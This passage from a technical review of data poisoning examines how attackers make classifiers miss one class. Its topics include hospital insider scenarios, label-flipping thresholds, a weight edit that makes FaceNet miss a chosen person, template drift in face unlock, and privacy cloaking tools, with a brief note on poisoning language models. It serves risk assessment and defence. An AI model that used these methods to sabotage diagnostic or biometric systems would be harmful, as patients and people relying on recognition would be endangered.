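| Convolutional networks for images | 100–500 | 70–95% | Variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, some medical images |
| Vision transformers for images | 200–400 | 65–85% | General image benchmarks |
| Language models for documentation and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
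| Language models for decision support | 100–250 | 60–75% | Synthetic feedback |
| Language models trained by several institutions | 250 | At least 60% | Simulation with one malicious participant |
| Scheduling agents | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

All of these rates come from laboratory benchmarks, and many of the image tests used everyday photographs instead of medical scans. The success rate is the share of inputs with a trigger on which the model misbehaved, so it does not measure how much sensitivity a model loses for a disease on inputs without a trigger.

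Abtahi and colleagues conclude, partly from a study of large language models, that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the training set, so 250 bad images could compromise a model trained on a million. This may not hold for attacks that remove a class. In a backdoor attack, clean data never contain the trigger, so no clean example contradicts what the model learns about it. But when an attacker mislabels pneumonia images, the wrong labels compete with the correct labels on all the other pneumonia images.

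Two of the eight scenarios come close to removing a class. In one, an insider with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a pneumonia model's retraining data, and the model begins to miss pneumonia in certain demographic groups. If the patient's age or sex acts as the trigger, nobody has to add anything to the X-ray, and the attack removes a subgroup of the class. In the other scenario, one compromised institution among 20 to 50 makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers.

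The remaining six concern drug recommendations, operating-room schedules, organ allocation, triage in a crisis, a pretrained model sold to many hospitals, and fake patients. In the last, 200 to 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and report scripted symptoms, and software that transcribes the visits adds their false histories to the records used for later training. Abtahi and colleagues put the cost at up to $200,000 and acknowledge that the scheme has no precedent.

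Five of the scenarios are rated medium confidence and three low. None is rated high, which would require direct support from health care studies. The estimate that hospitals would often need 6 to 12 months to detect an attack is expert judgment, not a measurement. The scenarios are therefore useful for deciding which access to restrict, but not for estimating how often attacks occur.

### Real incidents

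One web search found no confirmed case of an attacker removing a class from a deployed biometric or diagnostic system, though a single search could easily miss one. The specialist literature is consistent with this result. Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview with Abtahi, states that the health care analysis does not claim that anyone is currently attacking such systems. The analysis ends by predicting that clinical AI will eventually be poisoned, which is a stronger claim than laboratory results and hypothetical scenarios can support.

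Hershkovitz presents four prominent "real-world" cases, but two are research demonstrations: the work of Carlini and colleagues on web collections, and an experiment on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In the warfarin experiment, poisoning changed the predicted dose for three-quarters of patients by an average of 93%, but no patient received those doses. The other two cases were actual campaigns, one against Tay and one by the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites whose articles have spread into Wikipedia and may reach language models from there. These campaigns show that people do corrupt sources from which AI systems learn, but neither involved a biometric or diagnostic classifier.

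Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already bought expired domains to poison image collections. In one collection, only one domain showed these signs, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no malicious case in a second, much larger collection either. Neither collection was of faces, so the check doesn't rule out an attack on a face collection.

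The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for most crimes. A hospital gets no alert when its model misses one disease, and if someone notices the gap, it looks like the gaps in ordinary models. Some attacks could therefore have gone unrecognised, but that doesn't mean attacks are common, and an unexplained gap in sensitivity is not evidence of sabotage.

### Motives and easier alternatives

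Hershkovitz considers insiders especially dangerous because employees, contractors and data partners already work with training data and labels. Insiders with a grievance tend to cause conspicuous damage, he argues, while those recruited by a state, a rival or a criminal group have reason to make subtle, lasting changes. Removing one class is more like the work of a recruited insider. Other possible attackers he names include competitors, suppliers, activists and criminals who want a fraud detector to overlook their transactions.

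Some claims about these groups are weakly supported. Hershkovitz writes that criminals now sell data poisoning as a service, but he cites only research papers, blog posts and web articles, and he names no customer or victim. He also mentions several recent incidents involving public model repositories but doesn't identify the incidents.

The motive is clearest for a police watchlist, because a wanted person benefits directly if the system stops recognising them. That person could bribe or threaten someone with access to the gallery. At a staff entrance, an administrator with a grudge might want to lock out a colleague. It is harder to see who would benefit from an attack on a diagnostic system. Abtahi and colleagues suggest insurers that want to pay fewer claims, rival health systems, and ideological groups that want to harm certain patients. However, an insurer that avoided paying for early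 treatment might later have to pay more for advanced disease.

Most of these people also have easier options. A wanted person can cover their face or avoid the camera. The administrator can suspend the colleague's account. Criminals inside a hospital network can encrypt its files and demand a ransom, which makes money sooner than poisoning a model to miss pneumonia. Poisoning makes more sense for the few attackers who need the damage to last, affect many people and look like an ordinary fault.

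Ordinary errors need no motive. The underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured and the ration cards that failed month after month in Andhra Pradesh had no known attacker. The comparison rests on examples rather than counts of attacks and errors, but it strongly favours error as the first explanation when a deployed model misses a class. Sabotage becomes more plausible where one person can change a template or a labelling rule unobserved and stands to gain from it. The model's errors would look the same in both cases, so investigators would need a record of who changed what, and when, to tell them apart.

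## How much corrupted data it takes to remove a class

Wrong labels compete with the correct labels on the rest of the victim class, so the number an attacker needs depends mainly on how large that class is. Suppose an attacker changes 250 of the victim class's labels in a training set of 100,000 images, which is 0.25% of the dataset. If the class is a rare disease with 500 images, half of them carry a wrong label, and the model may well fail to learn the class. If it is a common finding with 20,000 images, only 1.25% are mislabelled, and the model will learn it almost as well as it would have without the attack. A count such as the 250 poisoned examples in the health care analysis by Abtahi and colleagues is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the class.

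### Why the relabelled share matters

Most classifiers learn with a loss function called cross-entropy. For each training example it adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Suppose a share r of the victim class carries the label of one other class, the absorbing class, and the model can't tell the relabelled images from the rest. It then gives every image in the victim class the same probability q for the correct class and 1 − q for the absorbing class. Its average loss on these images is

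−(1 − r) log q − r log(1 − q)

When a share r of a class's training examples is relabelled as another class (the absorbing class), cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of q = 1 − r. If 1.25% of the examples are relabelled, that probability is 98.75%. At 40% it is 60%, so the model still predicts the correct class. The absorbing class becomes more likely only when more than half of the examples are relabelled.

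If a diagnostic score has its own threshold, the share of images that must be relabelled to remove a class depends on that threshold. If a hospital counts pneumonia as present only above a probability of 70%, relabelling 30% of the pneumonia images is enough to lose the class. With a threshold of 10%, the model would keep flagging pneumonia until the share reached 90%. In real training, the loss of a class is usually more gradual than in this calculation, because some images are easier than others and a large network can memorise individual wrong labels.

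Spreading wrong labels over all classes does much less harm to any one of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 5% of the labels wrong, a simple classifier lost 2.4 points of accuracy, and its average per-digit score fell by about the same amount. This 5% is 20 times the share of the dataset corrupted in the example above, but each digit kept most of its correct labels. If all the wrong labels had fallen on one of the ten digits, about half of that digit's images would have been mislabeled.

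In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) varied the share of relabelled data more directly. Ten participants in a federated system jointly retrained a model that classified hand-drawn sketches, and the malicious participants relabelled all their circles as donuts. The ten participants had 12,310 training sketches in total, including 1,381 circles.

| Malicious participants | Circles relabelled | Share of all training sketches | Share of circles | Test circles classified as donuts |
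|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 31 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 296 | 2.4% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 888 | 7.2% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| All 10 | 1,381 | 11.2% | 100% | 97.8% |

Five malicious participants had no effect because together they held only about a fifth of the circles. A different set of three held nearly two-thirds and did some damage. This supports the concern about a single specialist hospital that supplies most cases of a rare disease. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, but the difference between the last row and the others is far too large to be due to chance.

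### Small groups need few wrong labels

Jagielski and colleagues did much more damage with far fewer examples, because they attacked small groups. They did so even though they added mislabelled examples instead of changing existing labels, which takes twice as many examples. Relabelling 250 images in a class of 500 leaves 250 correct labels and 250 wrong ones. An attacker who can only add images has to add 500 to reach the same balance.

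In a paper last revised in May 2021, researchers sorted the images of CIFAR-10 into 100 groups of similar pictures and attacked the groups one at a time. In the worst-affected group, 126 added images raised the error rate by 74 percentage points. The added images equalled only 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, but they were about as numerous as the genuine images in the group.

The paper also reports the same kind of attack on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender, age and race. Adding 29 images to a training set of 7,000 raised the error for one group by 50 points. The model in this experiment predicts gender, not identity, although the paper calls UTKFace a face recognition dataset. The result therefore doesn't show that 29 images can make a system stop recognising somebody.

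Both figures are for the worst-hit of many groups. When the number of added images equalled the size of the group, the ten worst-hit groups averaged a rise of 52 points on CIFAR-10 and 33 on UTKFace. No group fell to zero accuracy, even when twice that many images were added. The attacks on the five worst-hit groups also lowered accuracy on the rest of the data by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on UTKFace. When the researchers chose the CIFAR-10 groups using a different network from the one under attack, the largest rise was only about 17 points. An attacker who doesn't know the model would therefore find it harder to identify a weak group.

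The wrong labels made up similar shares of the affected class or group in these results and those of Perifanis and Pavlidis, though the results seem to contradict each other when the labels are counted as a share of the whole dataset. In one experiment, wrong labels on 0.4% of the data, or about half of the group, raised the group's error by 50 points. In the other, wrong labels on 7.2% of the data, or nearly two-thirds of the class, made the model misread only about one circle in eight. The difference in damage still needs to be explained.

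Jagielski and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports the general rule for learners that choose between two labels and classify each group of similar examples by that group's own labels. If a training set of n examples comes from k such groups, an attack that adds at most n/k examples will change the learner's output more than half the time. With 100,000 examples and 200 groups, the attack needs at most 500 added examples, the size of an average group. The theorem applies exactly to some simple methods, such as those that classify an input by its nearest neighbours. For neural networks, there is only some experimental evidence of this behaviour.

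### Similarity to the absorbing class

Genuine members of the absorbing class can make the attacker's job easier if they look like members of the victim class. Suppose the victim class has v training examples, and the absorbing class has a examples that the model can't tell apart from them. After the attacker relabels a share r of the victim class, (1 − r)v examples support the correct answer and a + rv support the wrong one. The wrong answer wins when

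r > ½ (1 − a/v)

If no examples in the absorbing class look like the victim class, the attacker needs to relabel half of the victim examples. With one lookalike for every two victim examples, relabeling a quarter is enough. With as many lookalikes as victim examples, a model trained on clean data already misclassifies about half of the victim examples.

This may help to explain the most extreme result in the literature. *Poisoned Acoustics*, the study of vehicle sounds, reports that 48 wrong labels made a model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Those 48 recordings were 0.5% of the total but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. By the formula, mislabeling 26% of the trucks would be enough if about 86 training recordings of cars sounded just like trucks. Cars made up 84% of the data, so that is only about 1.5% of them.

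The study still calls for caution because it is a single-author preprint based on one small network. One row of its results also lists 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. Changing two or four times as many labels left the share of trucks classified as cars at about 95%. The test set was probably very small, because the paper gives one result as 94.87%, which matches 37 out of 39.

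The overall accuracy also raises doubt, because it was 87.6% both before the attack and after 48 labels had changed. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean model had recognised most of them, losing nearly all should have lowered accuracy by around two points. Perhaps other classes improved by the same amount, or perhaps the clean model recognised few trucks. Its accuracy is no evidence that it could recognise them, since a program that answered "car" every time would have scored 84%. The paper reports that the clean model classified about zero percent of trucks as cars, but that is hard to reconcile with the unchanged accuracy. The claim that 48 labels removed a working class therefore needs independent confirmation.

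Two classes can also look alike to people but be easy for a model to separate. Circles and donuts are similar drawings, but the model of Perifanis and Pavlidis classified 97.5% of all sketches correctly before the attack, so few donuts can have been hard for it to tell from circles. Jagielski and colleagues make the related suggestion that a group may be easier to attack if the model has low confidence on it.

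### Retraining a model that already knows the class

Wrong labels also have to overcome what the model has already learned. In experiments published in 2022, Zhao and Lao took a network that already classified CIFAR-10 with 81% accuracy and retrained it on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. Trucks were the victim class and aeroplanes the absorbing class. Changing only the labels of the poisoned trucks reduced sensitivity for trucks by 8.01 points.

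The poisoned images came in equal numbers from all ten classes, so about 50 of them were trucks. If the clean half was similarly balanced, roughly half of the trucks in the retraining set were mislabelled. A model trained on that set alone would have been close to the tipping point. But this network had already learned to recognise trucks from the 5,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

How much of that earlier learning survives retraining depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In their main experiment, Zhao and Lao used a low rate, close to the final rate of the original training. They then repeated the attack at other rates. The table gives the loss of sensitivity for trucks. In the last column, the attacker also altered the poisoned images themselves.

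| Learning rate | Labels only | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 4.46 points | 27.80 points |
| 0.00001 (main experiment) | 8.01 points | 51.14 points |
| 0.00004 | 25.51 points | 66.59 points |
| 0.0001 | 41.30 points | 65.90 points |

At the highest rate, plain label flipping made trucks lose 41 points, about five times the 8.01 points they lost in the main experiment, while no other class lost more than about 3. The smaller loss was therefore the result of gentle retraining, and it doesn't show that a model retrained more strongly would be safe.

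The size of the retraining set matters for a similar reason. If the set is small, the model changes too little during retraining for even a high share of relabelled images to do much damage. When Zhao and Lao kept half of the images poisoned but used only 100 images in total, accuracy on trucks fell by 1.14 points with label flipping and 4.92 with altered images. The network processed up to 128 images per step and went through the set 20 times, so 100 images gave it only 20 steps, compared with 160 for 1,000 images.

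Training before the attack probably explains much of the remaining gap between the results of Perifanis and Pavlidis and those of Jagielski and colleagues. The sketch model had already trained on 40,000 correctly labelled drawings, and the participants could change only its last layer. With 64.3% of the circles relabelled, the share classified as donuts was still rising slowly when training stopped after 50 rounds. The relabelled circles were also unusual, because the researchers had given the participants drawings that were difficult for the model to classify. The test circles were more typical, and 403 of the 500 had been in the original training data. The model may therefore have learned mainly to classify unusual circles as donuts.

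Jagielski and colleagues' larger networks were also trained first on other images, but these were general photographs without the labels that the attack later corrupted. On UTKFace, for example, the model had no earlier training on correct gender labels to counteract the wrong ones. The attack did more damage when training adjusted every layer of the network. Error in the ten worst-hit groups rose by an average of 33 points, compared with 13 points when training adjusted only the last layer.

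The relabelled share of a hospital's data matters much more when the hospital trains a general image model on its own X-rays for the first time than when it gives a finished pneumonia detector a light yearly update. Both models are pretrained, but the detector has already had a great deal of correct training on pneumonia, and the general model has had none.

### Changing the images as well as the labels

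Some attackers can alter the training images as well as their labels, so that each poisoned example has more influence on the finished model. Zhao and Lao write the nested optimization problems of the attacker and the developer, in simplified form, as

choose P to maximise L_victim(θ*), where θ* minimises L_others(θ) on D ∪ P

D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and θ is the model's parameters. L_victim is the model's loss on new images of the victim class, measured against their correct label. L_others is the training loss, measured with the labels of the other classes. It keeps the model accurate on those classes. Solving the problem exactly would require training a new model for every candidate P, so Zhao and Lao use a faster approximation.

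In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, altered images reduced the model's performance on trucks over six times as much as label flipping did. No other class lost more than 5.27 points, and aeroplanes gained 7. When the researchers instead relabelled all 500 poisoned images as aeroplanes, trucks lost 18 points but deer lost 33, so that attack damages the model widely rather than singling out one class.

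Altering images also remained more effective than flipping labels when fewer images were poisoned. With 100 altered images among 1,000, trucks lost 7.89 points, nearly as much as with 500 flipped labels. With 300 altered images, they lost 28.60 points.

Zhao and Lao also attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They retrained it on 1,000 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and its sensitivity for the victim class fell by 62 points. The clean images averaged only one per class, so the retraining data held almost no correct examples of the victim class to counter the attack. The other classes were harder to protect than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the features of one class are difficult to separate from those of 999 others.

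This attack requires more knowledge than changing labels does. In the main set-up, the attacker knows the clean training data, the training algorithm and its settings. Zhao and Lao write that the attack also works when the attacker knows only the network's design and pretrained parameters. That could be enough when a developer starts from a public model, but a contractor who only assigns labels may not know even that much.

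Altering the poisoned images doesn't always strengthen the attack. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on ten UTKFace groups, adding as many poisoned images as the group had members. When only the last layer could change, their slowest method increased the average rise in error from 8 points to 39, but took 5.4 hours on average. When all layers could change, a faster method reduced the average rise from 24 points to 18, and the slowest method was too slow to finish. Wrong labels alone are therefore a serious enough risk for developers to plan for.

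### Computing the smallest number of label changes

An experiment shows the effect of a given number of wrong labels, but fewer might have had the same effect. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to compute the minimum number needed in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, and asked how many training labels must change before such a classifier can fit the changed data and misclassify one chosen test example.

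Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the smallest amount of corrupted data that removes a class is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every case quickly for large datasets, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on the minimum.

The lower bound on the minimum number of label changes comes from splitting the training data into small parts, solving the problem exactly for each part and adding up the results. The sum can't exceed the true minimum, because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset also has to work for every part. The upper bound comes from finding a linear classifier that gets the test example wrong and counting the training labels it contradicts. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly, so the minimum can't be higher than that count.

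Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training examples. In one case, changing two labels in a set of more than a thousand was enough for a handwritten 0 to count as a 4. But the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and ordinary training may produce a different one. When the researchers changed the labels their method had found in the digit data and trained new classifiers, the classifiers got the test example wrong only 17% of the time. On several other datasets, they got it wrong in nearly every case.

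*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends such calculations to neural networks. One of its methods treats a prediction as a weighted vote of the training examples and searches for the label changes that shift the vote most. The number of changes found is again an upper limit on the number needed, since a smaller set might be enough.

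Both methods concern a single test example, while removing a class means changing the answer for most of its members. Results for single examples still give a minimum for the class. Suppose a developer computes the lower number for 100 test images of one disease, and the 50th smallest value is 40. Any 50 of those images include at least one with a value of 40 or more, so an attack on the labels must change at least 40 labels to make the model miss at least half of the images.

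This reasoning is sound but often gives a useless answer. In Gupta and colleagues' results, the average lower number was below one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, so for most test examples the method could not rule out that one wrong label would be enough.

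## How a face recognition system can be made to miss one person

Counting wrong labels reveals little about an open-set face recognition system, because the people it has to recognise were usually not in its training data. To make it miss an employee, an attacker has to separate the embeddings of new images from that employee's stored template. They can edit the model's weights so that it maps the employee's face badly, or shift the template. Other people try to avoid recognition by altering photographs of themselves before anyone collects them.

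### Removing one direction from the model

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) shows that someone who can edit a model file can make the model miss one chosen person without any training. The edit changes only the last layer and requires some pictures of the victim but none of anybody else. It works on unaltered pictures.

The edit exploits how a face model arranges images of different people. FaceNet, the model used in the experiments, turns an image of 76,800 numbers into an embedding of 512 numbers. The system compares embeddings only by direction, so each one can be treated as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a sphere. After training, the arrows for each person form a narrow cone, and a 512-dimensional space has room for a huge number of cones that are almost at right angles to each other.

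Suppose the victim's cone surrounds the north pole. The edit flattens the sphere onto the plane of its equator by deleting the part of every embedding that points north. Mathematicians call this a projection. If x is the arrow of length 1 at the centre of the victim's cone, an embedding v becomes

v − (v · x) x

The northward part was nearly everything the victim's pictures had in common. What is left comes from small differences between pictures, such as pose or lighting, and points in all directions. Other people's arrows already lie near the equator, so removing their northward part changes them very little.

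In a three-dimensional example, two pictures of the victim have the embeddings (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995). Their cosine is 0.98, which is an angle of about 11 degrees and a clear match. Setting the third coordinate to zero turns them into (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0), which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. These vectors are only a tenth as long as the originals, but the comparison ignores length, so a trivial difference between the pictures now decides the result. Two pictures of somebody else, at (0.995, 0.1, 0) and (0.995, −0.1, 0), already have a third coordinate of zero, so their cosine stays at 0.98.

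With 512 dimensions, the remainders rarely point in exactly opposite directions. A simplified calculation gives the typical result. Suppose that any two pictures of the victim have cosine c and share nothing except the direction x. Each embedding is then

√c · x + √(1 − c) · u

where u is an arrow of length 1 that is different for each picture and at right angles both to x and to the u of every other picture. Once x is gone, only the u parts are left, and their cosine is 0. A pair that scored 0.77 before the edit now scores 0, and so does a pair that scored 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, neither pair matches.

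For two embeddings at the same latitude φ, the angle above the equator, Zehavi and colleagues derive the effect of the edit as

1 − cosine after = (1 − cosine before) / cos² φ

In the worked example, cos² φ is about 0.01 for the victim, so a score of 0.98 becomes −1. For an unrelated person in 512 dimensions, cos² φ averages 511/512. A pair of that person's pictures that scored 0.7700 before the edit would score about 0.7695 after it, and a difference that small almost never changes the decision.

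### Results on FaceNet

To test the edit on faces that should be easy to recognise, Zehavi and colleagues chose the ten people with the most pictures in a collection of celebrity photographs. They ran the attack 100 times for each person, then tested the edited model on pairs of pictures of that person that they had not used in the attack. The model classified between 97.02% and 98.31% of these pairs as showing different people. They measured the effect on everybody else with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark on which the clean model scored 99.35%.

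| Edit | Pairs the model misjudged | Accuracy for other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.35% |
| One celebrity removed (ten separate tests) | 97.02–98.31% | 99.25–99.38% |
| All ten removed from the same model | 96.39–97.81% | 98.87% |
| Two dissimilar celebrities merged (four separate tests) | 98.14–98.47% | 99.23–99.33% |
| All four pairs merged in the same model | 97.91–99.07% | 98.98% |

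In seven of the ten single removals, accuracy for other people fell by less than 0.05 points, if at all. The largest loss was 0.10 points. A buyer who checked the model on the standard benchmark would see nothing unusual. Even with all ten people removed, the score fell by less than half a point. The ten edits also barely interfered with each other, so several attackers could each remove a different person from the same model without knowing about the others.

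The table's last two rows show the opposite effect, where the model treats two people as the same person. Suppose one person's embeddings cluster around (1, 0, 0) and another's around (0, 1, 0). The direction between the clusters is (1, −1, 0), and removing it puts both clusters at (0.5, 0.5, 0). After such an edit, the model matched pictures of Morgan Freeman with pictures of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time. An impostor could use this to travel on someone else's passport.

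Merging also spreads out each person's pictures, because it doubles 1 − cosine. Two pictures with a cosine of 0.77 would drop to 0.54, just above a threshold of 0.5, and a slightly worse pair would fail to match. The researchers adjusted the same layer further to correct for this, because otherwise an edit meant to let an impostor in could also make the system reject the real person.

A stricter threshold makes merging harder but removal easier. The researchers repeated their tests with a benchmark of people who look alike, which requires a stricter threshold. For randomly chosen victims, the share of image pairs that the edited model failed to match rose from 97.41% to 99.48%. For randomly chosen pairs of people, the success rate of merging fell from 94.82% to 77.48%. Tightening the threshold to keep impostors out therefore does not protect against removal.

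Enrolling the victim again doesn't help, because two new pictures of that person don't match each other either. For the same reason, a camera network could no longer link sightings of the victim on two different streets, a task that requires neither a template nor the person's name.

The attacker has to change the model after training and before the operator installs it, but doesn't need to know the threshold or who is in the gallery. Developers often retrain just the last layer of a public model, so a change there isn't suspicious in itself. But the basic form of the edit lowers the rank of that layer's weight matrix, which a tester can check.

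All these results come from FaceNet, a 2015 design. Newer face models train with large-margin losses, which enforce a minimum gap between different people. One web search found no test of the weight edit on such a model. Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoned training data alone could plant their impersonation triggers in newer models. Earlier work on large-margin models had also needed control over the training loss. Their finding is little evidence either way on whether a weight edit would make a newer model miss one person.

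A simplified calculation suggests that the edit might also work on newer models, because the result doesn't depend on how tightly a person's pictures cluster. The calculation assumes that the pictures have nothing else in common once their shared direction is removed, but real pictures often do. Two photographs taken in profile under the same lamp may still match, which could explain why 2% to 3% of the celebrity pairs still matched after the edit. If one person's pictures had more in common in a newer model, for example because they fell into a few tight groups, more pairs would still match.

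### Templates that drift away from their owners

A person's face changes with age, beards and glasses, and camera images change with the light, so many systems update the person's template automatically. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) distinguishes supervised updates, which require extra proof of identity, from unsupervised ones, which don't. Windows Hello, for example, required a PIN or password before an update. Apple's Face ID added a new picture after a successful unlock if the picture's quality was good enough. It could also update the template after a failed unlock if the user promptly entered the right passcode.

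An unsupervised system usually accepts a new picture only if it resembles the current template. Earlier updates may already have changed that template, so a series of small changes, each acceptable on its own, can move it far from the pictures the owner enrolled with.

Suppose a face recognition system stores one embedding per person, called a template, and accepts any picture whose embedding is within 60 degrees of it. The embeddings of the owner's pictures are at 0 degrees, and those of another person's pictures are at 90 degrees in the same plane. The owner's template starts at 0 degrees and moves towards the other person's embeddings.

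| Position of the template | Owner's score | Other person's score | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1.00 | 0.00 | The owner |
| 20 degrees | 0.94 | 0.34 | The owner |
| 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.71 | Both |
| 70 degrees | 0.34 | 0.94 | The other person |

The system accepts the impostor once the owner's template has moved 30 degrees, but it still recognizes the owner until the template has moved more than 60. Drift between those two points therefore lets the impostor in without locking the owner out. The owner's class is lost only when the drift passes 60 degrees.

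Whether an attacker can lock the owner out also depends on how the system stores pictures. If it keeps all its old pictures and accepts a match with any of them, new pictures can let an impostor in but can't lock the owner out, because the original pictures still match. If new pictures replace old ones, or if the system compares visitors with an average of the pictures, the template can gradually stop matching the owner.

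Biggio and colleagues had earlier studied this weakness in biometric systems that adapt to their users. Lovisotto and colleagues describe the attacker as submitting a series of pictures that gradually shift the victim's template towards the attacker's own face. Biggio and colleagues first assumed that the attacker knew the template, and later showed that the attack was feasible with limited knowledge of it. Their attack locks the owner out, because the template comes to match the attacker instead.

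Those experiments used Eigenfaces, an older recognition method that neural networks now greatly outperform. They also assumed that the attacker could submit digital images to the system and control every pixel. Lovisotto and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since an attacker with such access could submit a picture of the owner whenever they wanted to get in. This objection is convincing for an impostor, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to lock the owner out, because submitting the owner's picture wouldn't achieve that.

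In the researchers' experiments, the attacker stood in front of the camera and had one photograph of the owner, but didn't know the stored template. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten submitted pictures when the attacker knew which neural network the system used, and in about 15% when the attacker didn't. The researchers counted a success when the system accepted the attacker. They designed the attack to leave the owner's access intact, because an owner who kept being refused might enrol again and undo the attacker's work.

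The 70% therefore doesn't measure how easily someone could make a system miss its owner. Locking the owner out requires more drift, twice as much in the example above. But a saboteur doesn't need to move the template towards any particular face, since every direction leads away from the owner. These experiments don't show which of these two differences matters more.

Re-enrolment is an easy repair on a phone because the owner can do it alone, but an employee or a welfare claimant needs an official to do it. If the system keeps updating the same way afterwards, it may drift again.

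A face template can also drift without an attacker. When someone enters the correct passcode after a failed face unlock, the system treats the face it just captured as the owner's. A teenager who resembles a parent and knows the passcode could, in principle, add their own face to the parent's template without meaning any harm.

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a way to detect poisoned updates. Their detector compares the direction of successive updates, because an attacker has to keep pushing a template the same way, while ordinary changes tend to move it in varying directions. A growing beard or aging can also move a template steadily, so they tested the detector against such natural changes. When it was set to miss malicious updates and wrongly flag legitimate ones at the same rate, that rate, called the equal error rate, was between 7% and 14%. It detected over 99% of attacks after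 two submitted pictures. It would probably also detect a steady push meant to lock the owner out, but the experiments concerned impostors.

### Photographs altered for privacy

An operator can build a gallery from pictures on the web without asking the people in them. Some of those people alter their photographs before posting, so that the system will later fail to recognise them in unaltered pictures.

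The best-known tool for this is Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues, in *Fawkes*, presented as a defence against companies such as Clearview AI. It changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, but the change moves the photograph's embedding towards somebody else's. In simplified form, the tool looks for

the small change δ that minimises the distance between f(x + δ) and f(t)

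where x is the user's photograph, t is a picture of another person and f is a face model. If an operator enrols the user from such photographs, the template lies near the other person's cone. A security camera later takes an unaltered picture of the user, whose embedding lies in the user's own cone, and the two don't match.

In an open-set system, the model stays fixed, so Fawkes corrupts the template instead. Attacks on automatic updates corrupt templates in much the same way, but with Fawkes the person the template represents does it on purpose.

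The user can't know which model the operator uses. Fawkes therefore computes its changes on a publicly available model and relies on them to work on other models too. LowKey, which a different group released as a web application in January 2021, follows the same principle.

Another approach aims at systems that do train on the pictures. Its users add a pattern that makes their photographs too easy to learn from. The tool chooses the pattern δ together with a model's parameters θ to minimise the training loss:

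min over δ and θ of L(θ; x + δ, y)

Training normally makes a model learn features of the face that predict the person's correct label. If a suitable pattern is added to the training pictures, the pattern alone can predict the label, and training does little to make the model learn the face. In the class-wise version, every training picture of one person carries the same pattern. Researchers call these altered pictures unlearnable examples. New pictures of the person lack the pattern, so the model can't recognize the person in them. In the study described earlier, which covered 50 people in a much larger face dataset, models learned shortcuts of this kind.

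Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, obtained a larger effect than unlearnable examples by reversing their aim. They altered each picture until a model trained on clean data mistook it for someone else, but kept its correct label. On the WebFace collection, they altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. A model trained on the clean collection recognised these people in 86% of test pictures, compared with 16% after training with unlearnable examples and 8% with the new method.

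Any human reviewer would have judged the labels correct, but the pictures affected training like mislabelled data. Fowl and colleagues showed this on other image collections by giving each altered picture the label that the clean model had assigned to it. A new model trained on these pictures with their seemingly wrong labels classified ordinary images almost as well as one trained on clean data. The altered pictures therefore contained useful features of another class. If every picture of a protected person is altered, the effect resembles relabelling all of that person's pictures.

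When only part of the training data was altered, the model did about as well as if it had trained on the unaltered part alone, so altered pictures of a person don't cancel out what a model learns from that person's unaltered ones. The 8% figure comes from a model that trained on the protected people as classes, so it doesn't show how the method would affect a fixed model that matches faces against a gallery.

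### Why published photographs can't keep up

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that such tools can't protect anyone for long. Once an operator has copied a photograph, the user can no longer change that copy, but the operator can switch to a new model whenever one appears. The alteration therefore has to defeat every later model, including models whose developers have studied the tool, because the operator needs only one that works.

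Researchers tested the argument on pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person altered all the pictures of themselves that the operator would collect, and the operator then tried to identify that person in unaltered pictures. The researchers repeated this for 20 people with seven face models.

| Face model | Fawkes, July 2020 | Fawkes, April 2021 | LowKey, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
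| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Celeb1M, FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Little or no effect | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Protects |
| CLIP, retrained on faces (January 2021) | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

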